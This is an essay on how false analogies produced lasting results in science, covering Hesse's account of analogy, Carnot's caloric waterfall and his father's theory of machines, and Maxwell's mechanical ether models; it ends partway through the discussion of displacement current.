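# False but fruitful analogies in the history of science

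## What counts as a false analogy and as a lasting result

An analogy in science is a comparison between two systems that lets people use what they know about one to reason about the other. When an analogy proves wrong, people usually abandon the conclusions they drew from it too, but there are well-known exceptions. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot likened a heat engine to a waterfall. He relied on a theory of heat that physicists have since abandoned, but the limit he found on the work such an engine can do still stands. James Clerk Maxwell worked towards his equations for electricity and magnetism with the help of a mechanical medium, full of spinning vortices, that does not exist. Niels Bohr had electrons circle the atomic nucleus much as planets circle the sun. Electrons do not move this way, but his model gave the right wavelengths for the light that hydrogen emits.

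It is hard to say what such cases show. The false part of the comparison may have helped produce the result, or the result may have depended only on some true part. Possibly there is not much to explain, because people remember the false analogies that led to something and forget the rest. The question matters in practice to anyone who must reason from a comparison before they can check it, as researchers now do in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

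### The parts of an analogy

In an analogy, philosophers call the familiar system the *source* and the less understood one the *target*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy starts from known similarities between source and target, and concludes that because the source has a further feature, the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion can always turn out wrong. The philosopher Thomas Reid used such an argument in 1785 to suggest that other planets might have inhabitants, since, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes.

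In an analogy, people mostly carry relations from one thing to another. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, give the example of a bright student who reads that a cell is like a factory. She guesses that a cell takes in resources, uses them to keep itself running and turns out products, but she does not conclude that it contains bricks.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the British philosopher Mary Hesse gave the standard account of which features the two sides of an analogy share. She developed terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had used, and her main example was the kinetic theory of gases, which describes a gas as a crowd of molecules that fly about and strike the walls of their container. Physicists think of the molecules as tiny billiard balls. Both have mass, move, and pass on motion when they collide, and these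 shared features make up the *positive analogy*. Billiard balls are also coloured and shiny, and molecules are not, so colour and shine belong to the *negative analogy*. If nobody yet knows whether molecules share a feature of billiard balls, that feature belongs to the *neutral analogy*.

Predictions come from the neutral part of the analogy. Suppose a physicist accepts that molecules move and collide but does not know whether they take up room, as balls do. If they do, a gas under very high pressure should resist further squeezing more than the simple gas law predicts, because the molecules fill much of the space. An experiment can settle the question, and taking up room then becomes part of the positive or the negative analogy. The division reflects what people know at a given date, so a historian has to redraw it for each stage of a case.

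The essay *Models in Science* describes the billiard balls in this example as fictitious, with a smoothness and elasticity that no real ball could have. Real billiard balls lose a little motion at every collision, so a gas of them would soon settle on the floor. Physicists had removed this awkward difference between the balls and gas molecules before they started comparing the two.

### Likeness of form and likeness of make-up

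Hesse also separated two ways in which systems can be alike. A *material analogy* is a likeness in the properties or make-up of the two things. A *formal analogy* is a likeness in their equations or relations, and the things themselves may have nothing else in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates the formal kind with a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit. For small swings without friction, the angle θ of a pendulum of length l obeys

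θ″ = −(g/l) θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and the two dashes stand for the rate of change of the rate of change. In a circuit with a coil of inductance L, a capacitor of capacitance C and no resistance, the charge q on the capacitor obeys

q″ = −(1/LC) q

The equations for the pendulum and the circuit are the same except for their letters. The pendulum takes 2π√(l/g) to swing there and back, so replacing l/g with LC gives the circuit's period, 2π√(LC). This inference is safe even though the two systems are physically different.

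Many pairs of systems show both material and formal analogies. The likeness between echoes and reflections is a material analogy, which people noticed long before they had a theory of sound or of light. Once both theories existed, pitch turned out to have the same place in the theory of sound as colour has in the theory of light, which is a formal analogy. Hesse used "material" narrowly, for likenesses that anyone can observe without a theory. The wider sense, which includes any likeness of properties or make-up, is more useful for atoms and heat, where there is little to observe directly. It also covers cases that Hesse's narrow sense would hide, in which two systems turn out to be nothing alike in their make-up but the equations that someone carried from one to the other remain correct.

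### Suggesting an idea and supporting it

An analogy has a *heuristic* role when it suggests something to try, and an *evidential* role when it gives some reason to believe the suggestion. Often one argument does both. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve respects in which lightning agreed with laboratory electricity, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the sulphurous smell. He knew that pointed metal attracts laboratory electricity but not whether it attracts lightning. Since the two agreed wherever he could compare them, he thought they probably agreed here too, and he asked for the experiment. The list gave him the idea and a modest reason to expect success. Once someone had tried the experiment, the list added little to the evidence for or against the claim.

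Nobody can compute how strong that modest reason is. The obvious rule, counting likenesses and subtracting differences, fails in a case from the philosopher Peter Achinstein that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical form as "is congruent with", said of line segments. In both cases, each thing bears the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if it links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. The formal analogy is exact, but it doesn't support that inference because the shared form has no bearing on why swans flock.

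Scientists sometimes claim very little for their own analogies. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the comparison with the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only in a "very slight degree", and that he then tested whether the hypothesis could explain a large number of facts. Such an analogy supports a claim of *pursuit-worthiness*, that an idea deserves further work, which is separate from how likely the idea is to be true. Gentner and Jeziorski similarly distinguish the soundness of an analogy from the truth of what people infer from it. A comparison can match two systems relation for relation and still lead to a false conclusion about the target.

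### What makes an analogy false

Reasoning by analogy requires that the differences between source and target be irrelevant to the conclusion. If any difference made an analogy false, every analogy would be false. Molinari points out in *Disanalogies as a failure of De-idealization* that there is always some difference, or negative analogy, unless source and target are identical.

A large difference between two things can be irrelevant to an analogy between them, as a case from 1769 shows. The chemist Joseph Priestley started from the observation that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence on things inside it. A hollow shell of uniform density likewise exerts no gravitational pull on things inside it, because of how gravity weakens with distance. Suppose two matching narrow cones extend in opposite directions from any point inside the shell. If the patch of shell at the end of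 one cone is twice as far away as the other, it has four times the area, but each bit of it pulls a quarter as hard, so the two pulls cancel. The same is true of every other pair of patches. Priestley inferred that electrical force also falls off with the square of the distance. Electric charges can repel as well as attract, whereas gravity only attracts, but this difference does not affect the argument, because two opposite pushes would cancel in the same way. If Priestley had inferred from the same comparison that all charged bodies attract each other, his analogy between the two forces would have been false.

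An analogy is false when its users relied on or claimed a likeness that later turned out not to hold. To apply this definition, one has to find out what likeness the users relied on, which can be hard when they did not spell it out.

Three other things can be mistaken for a false analogy. The first is a false theory. When Carnot was young, most physicists thought heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that nothing can create or destroy. This was a mistake about heat itself, whether or not anyone compared heat with water. Carnot's waterfall is a false analogy only to the extent that he relied on heat passing through an engine undiminished, as water passes over a wheel. His case contains both errors, and they need to be treated separately.

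A deliberate fiction is a different case, because nobody believes it. Early in his work on electricity, Maxwell reasoned about an imaginary fluid but was careful not to claim that it existed. He wanted a clear physical picture without committing to the physics behind it. Howard's *Maxwell, Hertz, and Boltzmann on Models* (2012) quotes Maxwell's definition of a physical analogy as a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another". If the laws match in the way he said, the absence of the fluid does not refute the analogy.

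An analogy can also be an approximation. Physicists who treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid claim that it behaves like one in certain respects and to a certain accuracy, and within those limits they are right. Molinari takes an older example from Galileo, who compared the bones of small and large animals. If an animal were three times as long with the same shape, it would weigh 27 times as much but its bones would have only nine times the cross-section, so each square centimetre of bone would carry three times the load. The simple comparison works well enough for two animals of nearly the same size but fails badly for a mouse and an elephant. According to Molinari, whether an analogy has failed therefore depends on what its users want the model to describe and how rough an answer they will accept.

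These categories are not always distinct in practice. A physicist may begin with a fiction and come to half believe it, or present an idea as true and later defend it as an approximation.

### What can last

An analogy is *fruitful* if it contributed to a result that people still accept or use after abandoning or restricting the analogy. A *sterile* analogy left no such result, however much work it prompted. Molinari's example of an unfortunate analogy is that of Percival Lowell, who in the 1890s took the lines Giovanni Schiaparelli had reported on Mars for artificial canals like those on Earth.

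Lasting results can be of very different kinds. Carnot left a correct law and a method of proof that later physicists kept after they had dropped caloric. Maxwell left a set of equations. Lord Kelvin's idea that atoms are vortex rings in an invisible fluid led Peter Guthrie Tait to classify knots, and mathematicians later took over the problem of telling knots apart from physicists. Comparisons between brains and calculating machinery helped produce artificial neural networks, which are working devices.

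These results do not all have the same explanation. A law has to be true of the target, so it is puzzling when a false analogy leads to a true law. Some part of the reasoning must have matched the facts, or else its errors happened to cancel out. A table of knots is right or wrong as mathematics, whatever atoms are like, so the vortex atom only had to give someone a reason to compile it. An engineer can build a useful network from a wrong picture of the brain, because the network only has to work.

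Each case therefore raises two questions, whether the result lasted and whether people would have reached it without the analogy. The first is usually easy to answer. The second concerns a history that did not happen, so the evidence is indirect. One kind of evidence comes from the derivation. If the conclusion no longer follows without the false assumption, the assumption was a *working posit*; otherwise it merely accompanied the result. Another kind is that somebody else reached the same result by a different method. Priestley's law lasted, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb established it by measurement in the 1780s, which suggests that physics would have had it without the hollow-shell analogy. But Coulomb knew Newton's law of gravity, and he may have learned what to look for from the same comparison.

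An assumption can also be unnecessary for deriving a result and still have led a particular person to think of that result. The two tests can therefore give different answers for the same case, and both answers are valid.

### Whether a finished theory still needs its analogy

Physicists and philosophers argued over a version of the second question long ago. The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) thought that a complete theory does not need the models that helped people find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* counts the rejection of models in physics among his key ideas. He held that a physical theory is a system of mathematical propositions that represents and classifies experimental laws, and that a picture of wheels or fluids adds nothing to it. His main targets were Maxwell and other British physicists. According to *Duhem on Maxwell*, he hinted that they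 were confused about the aim of a theory, perhaps because they mistook the model for the theory and what it depicts for something real, but he did not ultimately accept that explanation. He also objected to mathematical models such as vector algebra and quaternions (two ways of calculating with quantities that have a direction) as much as to mechanical models, and for the same reasons.

Duhem rejected models of both kinds, but he was willing to use the structure of one theory as a guide in building another. Bordoni (2012), in *Unearthing a Buried Memory*, describes how Duhem built his thermodynamics on a structural analogy with analytical mechanics, the abstract mathematical treatment of motion.

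The English physicist Norman Campbell took the opposite view in *Physics: The Elements* (1920), for two reasons. First, anyone can invent many hypotheses that imply a given set of laws, so implying those laws cannot be what makes one hypothesis worth having. In Fourier's theory of heat conduction, Campbell wrote, only the analogy "distinguishes the theory from the multitude of others". Second, as the encyclopedia entry *Campbell, Norman Robert (1880–1949)* explains his view, the ideas in a theory often cannot be defined in terms of anything measurable. They get their meaning from an analogy with laws that people already understand, so a theory without its analogy loses part of its content. For example, nobody in the nineteenth century could measure the speed of a single molecule, but the phrase made sense because everyone knew what it meant for a ball to have a speed.

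Hesse opened her book with a dialogue between a follower of each man. Her own answer relied on the neutral analogy and leaned towards Campbell, though on somewhat different grounds. Without the billiard balls, the equations of the kinetic theory still fit everything already known, so Duhem has a good case when a theory has stopped growing. But physicists want to extend their theories to new phenomena, and the equations alone don't suggest how. A physicist who still pictures billiard balls will think to ask whether molecules take up room. CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models* quotes her remark that analogies suggest extensions because "more is known about the analogy" than about the subject of the theory.

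This is a good reply to Duhem, but it establishes only that analogies have a heuristic role. The same guidance can also mislead. For many years some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as resonators, like tuning forks, and searched the spectral lines of glowing gases for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. They explored this neutral analogy diligently, but quantum theory later explained the lines in a way that had nothing to do with tuning forks.

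## How Carnot reached a true limit on heat engines from a false theory of heat

In the early 1820s steam engines were draining mines, forging iron and driving ships, but nobody knew how much better they could become. Some engineers proposed replacing steam with air, or with the vapour of alcohol or mercury. Sadi Carnot asked whether there was a limit that no design could pass, and his *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824) argued that there was. The most work anyone can get from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot body that supplies the heat and the cold body that receives it.

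### Falling water and falling heat

According to the caloric theory, a body warms by taking in caloric and cools by giving it out. In a steam engine, caloric leaves the furnace, enters the water in the boiler and turns it to steam. The steam pushes a piston and then goes to the condenser, where cold water turns it back to liquid and carries the caloric away. If caloric cannot be destroyed, all the caloric that leaves the furnace must reach the condenser, so the engine cannot get its work by consuming it. Carnot concluded that the work comes from caloric moving from a warm body to a cold one.

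Measurements gave Carnot little reason to doubt that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in. The engineer Milivoje Kostic (2025), in *2024 ‘Key Reflections’ on the 1824 Sadi Carnot’s ‘Réflexions’*, points out that the engines of the time turned less than 5% of their heat into work. At 3%, an engine that takes in 1,000 units of heat passes on 970, a difference that was hard to measure at the time.

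Carnot compared caloric passing through an engine to water falling over a waterwheel, with the difference in temperature corresponding to the height of the fall. The work available from a waterfall depends on how much water falls and how far, and no wheel can produce more. Likewise, he wrote, a given quantity of caloric falling between two given temperatures can yield only so much work, whatever the engine. A waterfall twice as high yields twice the work, but Carnot said he did not know whether the work from heat was proportional to the difference in temperature, so he left proportionality in what Hesse calls the neutral analogy.

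Carnot's analogy between a heat engine and a water wheel fails because all the water that enters the wheel also leaves it, while an engine turns some of the heat it takes in into work. The best possible engine working between the temperatures of boiling and freezing water turns 268 of every 1,000 joules of heat into work and releases the other 732 as heat.

The philosopher of science John Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, notes that Carnot introduces the waterfall in his book only after the proof, as an illustration. The waterfall is therefore not a premise of the proof, though it may still have led Carnot to the idea, since people rarely write things down in the order in which they thought of them. The proof does require caloric to pass through an engine undiminished, but Carnot took that assumption from the physics of his day rather than from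 the analogy.

### Running an engine backwards

Carnot's proof depends on an imaginary engine that can run equally well in either direction. In the more careful of his two versions, the engine is a cylinder of air with a piston, and it goes through four stages:

1. The air touches the hot body and slowly expands, pushing the piston out. It takes in heat and stays at the hot body's temperature.
2. Someone removes the hot body. The air keeps expanding and, with no heat coming in, cools to the temperature of the cold body.
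3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it. It gives out heat and stays at the cold body's temperature.
4. Someone removes the cold body. Further compression warms the air until it is back in its original state.

Hot air pushes harder than cold air at the same volume, so the expansion yields more work than the compression uses, and each cycle produces net work. Each stage can also run in reverse. The engine then consumes work and carries heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

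The engine is reversible because the air never touches anything noticeably warmer or cooler than itself. If hot air touched a much colder body, heat would flow across without pushing a piston, so the fall in temperature would produce no work. No slight adjustment would reverse the flow.

Suppose the hot body is at 373 K and the cold one at 273 K, the boiling and freezing points of water on the absolute scale, which starts from the lowest possible temperature. Suppose also that 1,000 units of caloric fall through the reversible engine and yield 268 units of work. The figure of 268 is modern because, as Kostic notes, Carnot established what the limit depends on but gave no formula for it. But the argument works with any figure.

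Suppose someone claims to have a better engine, which gets 300 units of work from the same fall of 1,000 units of caloric. It could use 268 of those units of work to drive the reversible engine backwards. The reversed engine would lift 1,000 units of caloric from the cold body to the hot one, exactly as many as the better engine let fall. Both bodies would then be as they were at the start, with 32 units of work left over. The two engines could repeat this forever, producing work without consuming anything.

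Carnot called such a creation of motive power "inadmissible", so the better engine cannot exist. The argument does not depend on the rival's design, so it rules out any better engine, including one that runs on mercury vapour or the expansion of a metal bar. If the rival is also reversible, the two engines can swap roles, so neither can outdo the other. All reversible engines working between the same two temperatures must therefore yield the same work from the same heat.

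The ban on perpetual motion in this argument is weaker than the conservation of energy. Norton observes that Carnot only needed to assume that nobody can create motive power without using something up. Carnot did not need to assume that motive power can never disappear, so a reader who thought it vanishes in every collision could have accepted the proof.

Carnot knew that another of his assumptions was less secure. In a footnote to the air-cylinder version, he wrote that he had tacitly assumed that a body which returns to its original state has given out exactly as much heat as it took in. He said that nobody had ever questioned this and that denying it would overthrow the whole theory of heat. He added that the foundations of that theory needed very careful examination.

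### Why the proof fails, and how Clausius and Thomson repaired it

In the 1840s the English physicist James Joule showed by experiment that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat. If work can turn into heat, then heat is not a fluid of fixed quantity, and an engine might run by turning heat into work. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was in touch with Joule from 1847 but did not give up Carnot's assumption at once. In January 1849, in *An Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat*, he still described the theory as resting on a principle that people generally accepted as an axiom.

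Repeating the same coupling with energy conserved instead of caloric shows what happens to the proof. The reversible engine takes 1,000 J from the hot body, does 268 J of work and gives the remaining 732 J to the cold body. The rival takes 1,000 J, does 300 J of work and gives up 700 J. As before, 268 J of the rival's work drives the reversible engine backwards. The hot body gets back its 1,000 J, and 32 J of work are left over. But the cold body has received 700 J and lost 732 J. The 32 J of work have therefore come from the cold body, which is now slightly colder, and not from nothing.

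So the rival no longer leads to a contradiction. In 1851 Thomson wrote in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* that Carnot's original demonstration "utterly fails", but that this was no reason to think the conclusion false. The conclusion had seemed so probable to him that he had based an investigation on it and Joule's principle before he had a valid proof of it.

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius coupled the engines slightly differently. In his version, all 300 J of the rival's work drives the reversed engine, which draws 819 J from the cold body and delivers 1,119 J to the hot one. The rival takes 1,000 J from the hot body and gives 700 J to the cold one, so overall 119 J moves from cold to hot, with no work left over.

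| What the person coupling the engines assumes | Hot body | Cold body | Work left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caloric is conserved | unchanged | unchanged | 32 units, from nothing |
| Energy is conserved; the hot body gets back what it gave | unchanged | loses 32 J | 32 J |
| Energy is conserved; the rival's work all goes into the reversed engine | gains 119 J | loses 119 J | none |

In the last two rows of the table, the energy balances. If the conservation of energy were the only law, a ship could drive its propellers by cooling the sea, and a cup of tea could come to the boil by chilling the room. Nobody has ever seen either happen. Clausius in 1850 and Thomson in 1851 each turned this experience into an axiom. Clausius's axiom, as Thomson gives it, is that no machine can carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one without outside help. Thomson's own is that no machine made of lifeless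 matter can get work by cooling something below the temperature of the coldest object around it. Either axiom makes the rival engine impossible again, and Carnot's limit follows. Physicists call the axiom, in either form, the second law of thermodynamics. The first law is the conservation of energy.

Thomson said that each axiom follows from the other. Using the numbers above, suppose 119 J of heat could pass unaided from the cold body to the hot one. That heat could then drive a reversible engine, which would do 32 J of work and return 87 J to the cold body. The net result would be 32 J of work obtained by cooling the cold body, contrary to Thomson's axiom. Conversely, anyone who could get 32 J of work by cooling the cold body could use it to rub the hot one. This would warm the hot body by 32 J, contrary to Clausius's axiom.

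The historian C. W. Smith notes that Clausius was responding to Thomson's account of 1849, and that Thomson knew of Clausius's paper when he published in 1851. Thomson credited Clausius with the first correct proof but said he had found his own before he knew of Clausius's. Both men kept Carnot's method of pairing a reversed engine with a supposedly better one, and changed only the absurd conclusion that follows from the pairing.

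The limit also gave physics a new way of defining temperature. An ordinary thermometer depends on how mercury or some other substance happens to expand, but a reversible engine works equally well with any substance. Thomson saw that Carnot's theory therefore offered an absolute measure of temperature, and he first proposed such a scale while he still accepted that heat was conserved. In the version he adopted later, two temperatures stand in the same ratio as the heat a reversible engine takes in at one and gives out at the other. If the engine takes in Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out Q₂ at T₂, then Q₂/Q₁ = T₂/T₁. The work is Q₁ − Q₂, so the fraction of the heat that becomes work is

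1 − T₂/T₁

which for 373 K and 273 K is 100/373, or 26.8%.

### Which steps needed caloric

Some of Carnot's steps hold whether heat is a fluid or a form of energy. A reversible engine run backwards uses as much work as it produces when run forwards, and the heat flow at each end reverses direction but stays the same in amount. The advice to avoid contact between bodies at different temperatures is also sound on both theories, because heat that passes directly between them does no work. The rule that work cannot be created from nothing does not depend on caloric either, and physicists still accept it.

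Carnot needs the assumption that caloric is conserved when he adds up the effects of the two engines. He knows that the hot body has regained all its caloric, and he infers that the cold body must also have returned to its original state. Without conservation, this inference fails, and so does his argument that the combined engines would produce perpetual motion. Conserved caloric is therefore a working posit of his derivation.

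Carnot's false assumption led to a true conclusion because, if caloric is conserved, the impossibility of getting work from nothing also rules out what the second law forbids. If caloric could flow unaided from a cold body to a hot one, then on Carnot's theory it could fall back through an engine and do work, leaving both bodies as they were. That would be work from nothing, so anyone who believed in conserved caloric and rejected perpetual motion also had to reject the unaided flow. After Joule's discovery, the second prohibition no longer followed from the first, because the work would have a source in the heat of the cold body. Carnot had relied on a true principle that he never had to state. For this kind of reason, caloric often comes up in arguments over whether a theory's success is a reason to believe it.

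The caloric theory also led Carnot to put the cold body at the centre of his theory of engines, which is why Norton calls it a fortuitous error. Someone who started from the idea that engines convert heat into work would naturally look for an engine that converts all of it, and might see the condenser as a defect to eliminate. Carnot thought the caloric had to go somewhere, so he considered the cold body as essential as the furnace. He had another argument for the cold body, that steam will not condense if everything around it is as hot as the boiler, but this argument concerns steam, and he wanted a theory of every possible heat engine.

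The waterfall comparison becomes exactly true, as Kostic explains, if the water corresponds to the quantity Clausius later named entropy instead of to heat. The heat entering the reversible engine, divided by its absolute temperature, is 1,000/373, or 2.68 joules per kelvin. The heat leaving it gives 732/273, which is also 2.68, so entropy passes through the engine undiminished. Multiplying this quantity by the fall of 100 degrees gives the work, 268 J, which is therefore proportional to the height of the fall, as it is for water.

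Carnot compared water to heat, and that analogy was false. Some writers have suggested that his caloric was something like entropy, which would make the analogy true. Kostic rejects this, and Carnot's own words support Kostic's view. In a footnote Carnot says that he uses "quantity of caloric" and "quantity of heat" interchangeably, and he refers to measuring them with a calorimeter, which measures heat. Even comparing water to entropy works only for ideal engines, because a real engine produces additional entropy as it runs, while a badly made waterwheel does not produce additional water.

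Carnot may not have been fully convinced of the caloric theory himself. In the footnote defending the ban on perpetual motion, he asks whether heat could be anything other than some kind of motion. Norton quotes a private note that goes further, in which Carnot wonders whether heat is a vibration of molecules, which would make a quantity of heat a quantity of motive power. In an 1890 English edition of Carnot and Kelvin's *Reflections on the motive power of heat*, the editor Robert Thurston reports that Carnot estimated one unit of heat to be equivalent to about 370 kilogram-metres of work. The modern figure is about 427.

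It is not clear when he wrote these notes. Norton says they apparently came before the book, while Thurston held that Carnot developed the idea gradually and stated it clearly only in his later writings. If Norton is right, Carnot published a proof that relied on a theory he already had reasons to doubt. If he had acted on those doubts in 1824, he would have had a plausible limit but no valid way to prove it, as Thomson did about 25 years later.

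### Lazare Carnot's machines

Norton argues that another analogy mattered more than the waterfall that textbooks repeat. Sadi's father, Lazare Carnot, published a general theory of machines, *Essai sur les machines en général*, in 1783. He wanted to know what levers, winches, pumps and waterwheels have in common, and under what conditions they transmit motion with the least loss.

Lazare built his theory on collisions between perfectly hard bodies, which do not bounce. Two such bodies that meet head-on stick together, and some of their motion disappears. He measured motion by *vis viva*, the mass of a body times the square of its speed, which is twice what physicists now call kinetic energy. For any set of colliding bodies he found that

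Σ mW² = Σ mV² + Σ mU²

where m is the mass of each body, W its speed before the collision, V its speed afterwards, and U the speed it loses, taking direction into account. The sign Σ means that one adds up the terms for all the bodies. The last term is the loss.

The loss depends on the square of U, so it shrinks if the speed changes in small steps. Norton shows this by replacing one collision with N gentler ones, each changing the speed by U/N. Each gentle collision destroys 1/N² as much *vis viva* as the single shock, so all N together destroy 1/N as much. Ten steps, for example, cut the loss to a tenth. Lazare concluded that a machine works best when it has no shocks and its motion changes only by imperceptible degrees.

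He also described a class of "geometrical" movements, which avoid shocks and can run exactly in reverse. One of his examples was a winch with a light weight hanging from a large wheel and a heavy weight hanging from a narrow axle. As long as both cords stay taut, lowering the light weight raises the heavy one, and vice versa. If a cord goes slack, the movement is no longer reversible.

Sadi's theory has a counterpart for each of these ideas. A shock corresponds to contact between bodies at different temperatures, and the geometrical movement corresponds to the reversible engine. Lazare wanted motion to change imperceptibly, and Sadi wanted heat to pass only across imperceptible differences of temperature. Lazare also wrote that the form of a waterwheel hardly matters if the wheel avoids shocks and takes all the motion out of the water. Sadi reached a similar conclusion about the choice of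 steam, air or alcohol as an engine's working substance.

Lazare's hard bodies failed as a foundation for mechanics. The kinetic theory of gases, developed later in the nineteenth century, needs molecules that bounce off each other without loss, and Lazare's bodies do not bounce at all. But Norton points out that with perfectly bouncing bodies Lazare would have had no loss to minimise, and so no method for his son to copy. The loss in collisions between hard bodies made his theory a good model for heat engines, in which waste is always a danger.

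The mistaken claim that collisions simply destroy motion led Lazare to study loss, but the analogy between his machines and Sadi's engines holds without it. In both, an unbalanced push wastes power, whether the push comes from a difference in speed or a difference in temperature. Norton tests how much depends on Lazare's hard bodies by replacing them with friction. If a body moves a distance L against a frictional force kv, where v is its speed and k is a constant, it loses energy kvL, which becomes as small as one likes if the body moves slowly enough. The gentlest process therefore still wastes least, even without hard bodies. The analogy also holds when energy replaces caloric in the account of Sadi's engines.

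The analogy breaks down in one respect. Lazare's winch can turn at a steady speed while the forces on it balance perfectly, but no heat flows between two bodies at the same temperature. Taken literally, Sadi's reversible engine has to be in balance and changing at once. He said that the temperature difference could be as small as one pleased, and compared it to the vanishing quantities of calculus. Norton considers the idea contradictory as it stands, and suggests that Sadi may have trusted his father's model too much to notice. The result still holds, because one can replace the impossible engine with a series of possible ones that come ever closer to the limit.

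The evidence that Sadi took these ideas from his father is circumstantial. In his introduction he praises the complete theory of machines driven by water, wind or animals, and says that heat engines need one like it. Norton reads this as a description of Lazare's essay, although Sadi does not name it there. A better clue is Sadi's claim that in a perfect engine every transfer of heat should come with a change of volume, which would produce work. The modern theory doesn't require this of each separate transfer. Lazare had demanded that a machine spend all its activity on the intended effect, and Norton thinks that Sadi may have applied this standard to each step of the engine. The two men could have reached a good idea independently, but it is harder to explain without borrowing why they would share a requirement that neither problem calls for.

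Norton says we cannot know whether Sadi would have looked for a general theory at all without his father's example, but he offers one comparison. In his 1827 handbook *The Steam Engine*, Thomas Tredgold went through boilers, furnaces and pipes one at a time, tabulated the properties of water, alcohol, ether and turpentine, and concluded that water was the best fluid. He knew the same machines as Carnot but did not look for a limit common to all of them. One handbook cannot show what every engineer of the 1820s would have done, but it suggests that steam engines alone did not make Carnot's question obvious.

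## How far Maxwell's mechanical ether led him to electromagnetic theory

Most physicists of the 1850s treated electric and magnetic forces much as they treated gravity, as one body acting on another across the space between them. The English experimenter Michael Faraday thought instead that the forces pass through that space along lines, such as those that iron filings trace around a magnet. Faraday wrote almost no mathematics, but the German physicist Wilhelm Weber had a mathematical theory of charges and currents that assumed action at a distance. In 1855 Maxwell, then 24, set out to put Faraday's lines into mathematical form.

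### An imaginary fluid

In *On Faraday's Lines of Force* (1855–56), Maxwell pictured the lines as thin tubes carrying an incompressible fluid. The direction of a tube represents the direction of the force, and the speed of the fluid represents its strength. If a small source emits fluid evenly in all directions, the same amount crosses every sphere centred on the source each second. A sphere twice as wide has four times the surface area, so the fluid crosses it at a quarter of the speed. The force from an electric charge weakens with distance in the same way.

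Maxwell called the fluid "purely imaginary", and his "physical analogy" was of the kind that Hesse calls formal. He took the method from William Thomson, who in 1842 had matched the flow of heat with electrical attraction. *Maxwell's Early Unitary View of Electricity and Fluid Mechanics* quotes a passage explaining that a solved problem about attraction becomes a solved problem about heat when a centre of attraction is replaced with a source of heat, and potential with temperature. Yet physicists thought that heat passed from each part of a body to the next, while attraction acted at a distance. Since the same mathematics fitted both, its success gave no reason to prefer Weber's picture to Faraday's.

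Maxwell wanted a method between bare equations, which he thought made people lose sight of the phenomena, and physical hypotheses, which could make them rash. Bokulich, in *Maxwell, Helmholtz, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Method of Physical Analogy*, describes this middle way as "embodied" mathematics. The symbols stand for something a person can picture, such as a flow, but the picture need not be of the system under study. Thomson had compared two real systems, whereas Maxwell invented one of the systems he compared. In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz reversed the analogy, borrowing from electromagnetism to study vortices in fluids.

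Maxwell could not explain everything he wanted to with the fluid analogy. Faraday had found that a changing magnetic field drives a current through a nearby wire. He suspected that a wire in a steady field is already in a special condition, which he called the electro-tonic state, and that a change in this state produces the current. Maxwell could represent the state by a quantity with a size and direction at each point, but he admitted he could not yet explain it without "mere symbols".

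### Cells and idle wheels

In *On Physical Lines of Force*, published in parts in 1861 and 1862, Maxwell looked for a mechanism behind magnetism. Faraday had discovered in 1845 that a magnet can rotate the plane in which polarised light vibrates as it passes through glass. Thomson and Maxwell took this as a sign that something in a magnetic field is turning. Maxwell therefore imagined space filled with an ether of tiny cells that spin around the magnetic lines, faster where the field is stronger. A spinning cell bulges in the middle and shortens along its axis, as the Earth does slightly. Rows of such cells pull along their length and push sideways, as Faraday had said magnetic lines do.

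Two neighbouring cells that spin the same way will rub, because their touching surfaces move in opposite directions. Engineers solve this problem by putting an idle wheel between two gears. Maxwell put a layer of small round particles between the cells. If both cells spin equally fast, a particle between them turns on the spot, but if one spins faster, the particle also moves along. A stream of moving particles is an electric current. NYU's *Maxwell*, a set of lecture notes, gives the resulting law, in modern symbols, as

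j = ∇ × H

where j is the flow of particles and H is the spin of the cells. The expression ∇ × H, the *curl* of H, measures how the spin changes from side to side across the axes. Read electrically, with H as the magnetic field, this is Ampère's law, which connects a current with the magnetism around it.

The same machinery reproduces Faraday's discovery about changing fields. Suppose someone switches on a current, so that a row of particles starts moving to the right. It sets the cells beside it spinning. These cells act on the next row of particles, and since the cells beyond are still at rest, that row rolls to the left. This is a second current, opposite to the first. Electrical resistance soon stops the second row from moving along, and its particles then spin in place and set the farther cells turning too. When someone switches off the first current, the nearer cells stop, but the farther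 ones keep going for a while and push the second row to the right. Faraday had seen just such a pair of brief currents in opposite directions, with none while the first current was steady. The law is

∇ × E = −∂(μH)/∂t

where E is the force the cells exert on the particles, which corresponds to the electric field, and μ is the density of the cells. The right-hand side is the rate at which the cells lose spin momentum.

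### Elastic cells and the speed of light

So far the model could not represent a charged body. If j = ∇ × H, as much current leaves any region as enters it, so charge can never pile up. But charge does pile up in a capacitor, which is two metal plates with a gap between them. Current flows onto one plate and away from the other, and none crosses the gap.

Maxwell's answer was to make the cells elastic. In a metal, the particles can pass from cell to cell. In an insulator they stick to the surfaces of the cells, so a force can only distort the cells and shift the particles slightly, and the cells spring back when the force stops. The distortion corresponds to the electric field, and Maxwell called the shift *displacement*. While the shift is growing or shrinking, particles are moving, and he counted this motion as a current too, the *displacement current*. The law becomes

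J = ∇ × H − ε ∂E/∂t

where J is the current and ε measures how easily the cells give way. Currents no longer have to form closed loops, so charge can collect. In the model it is a surplus of particles on the surface of the insulator where it meets a metal plate.

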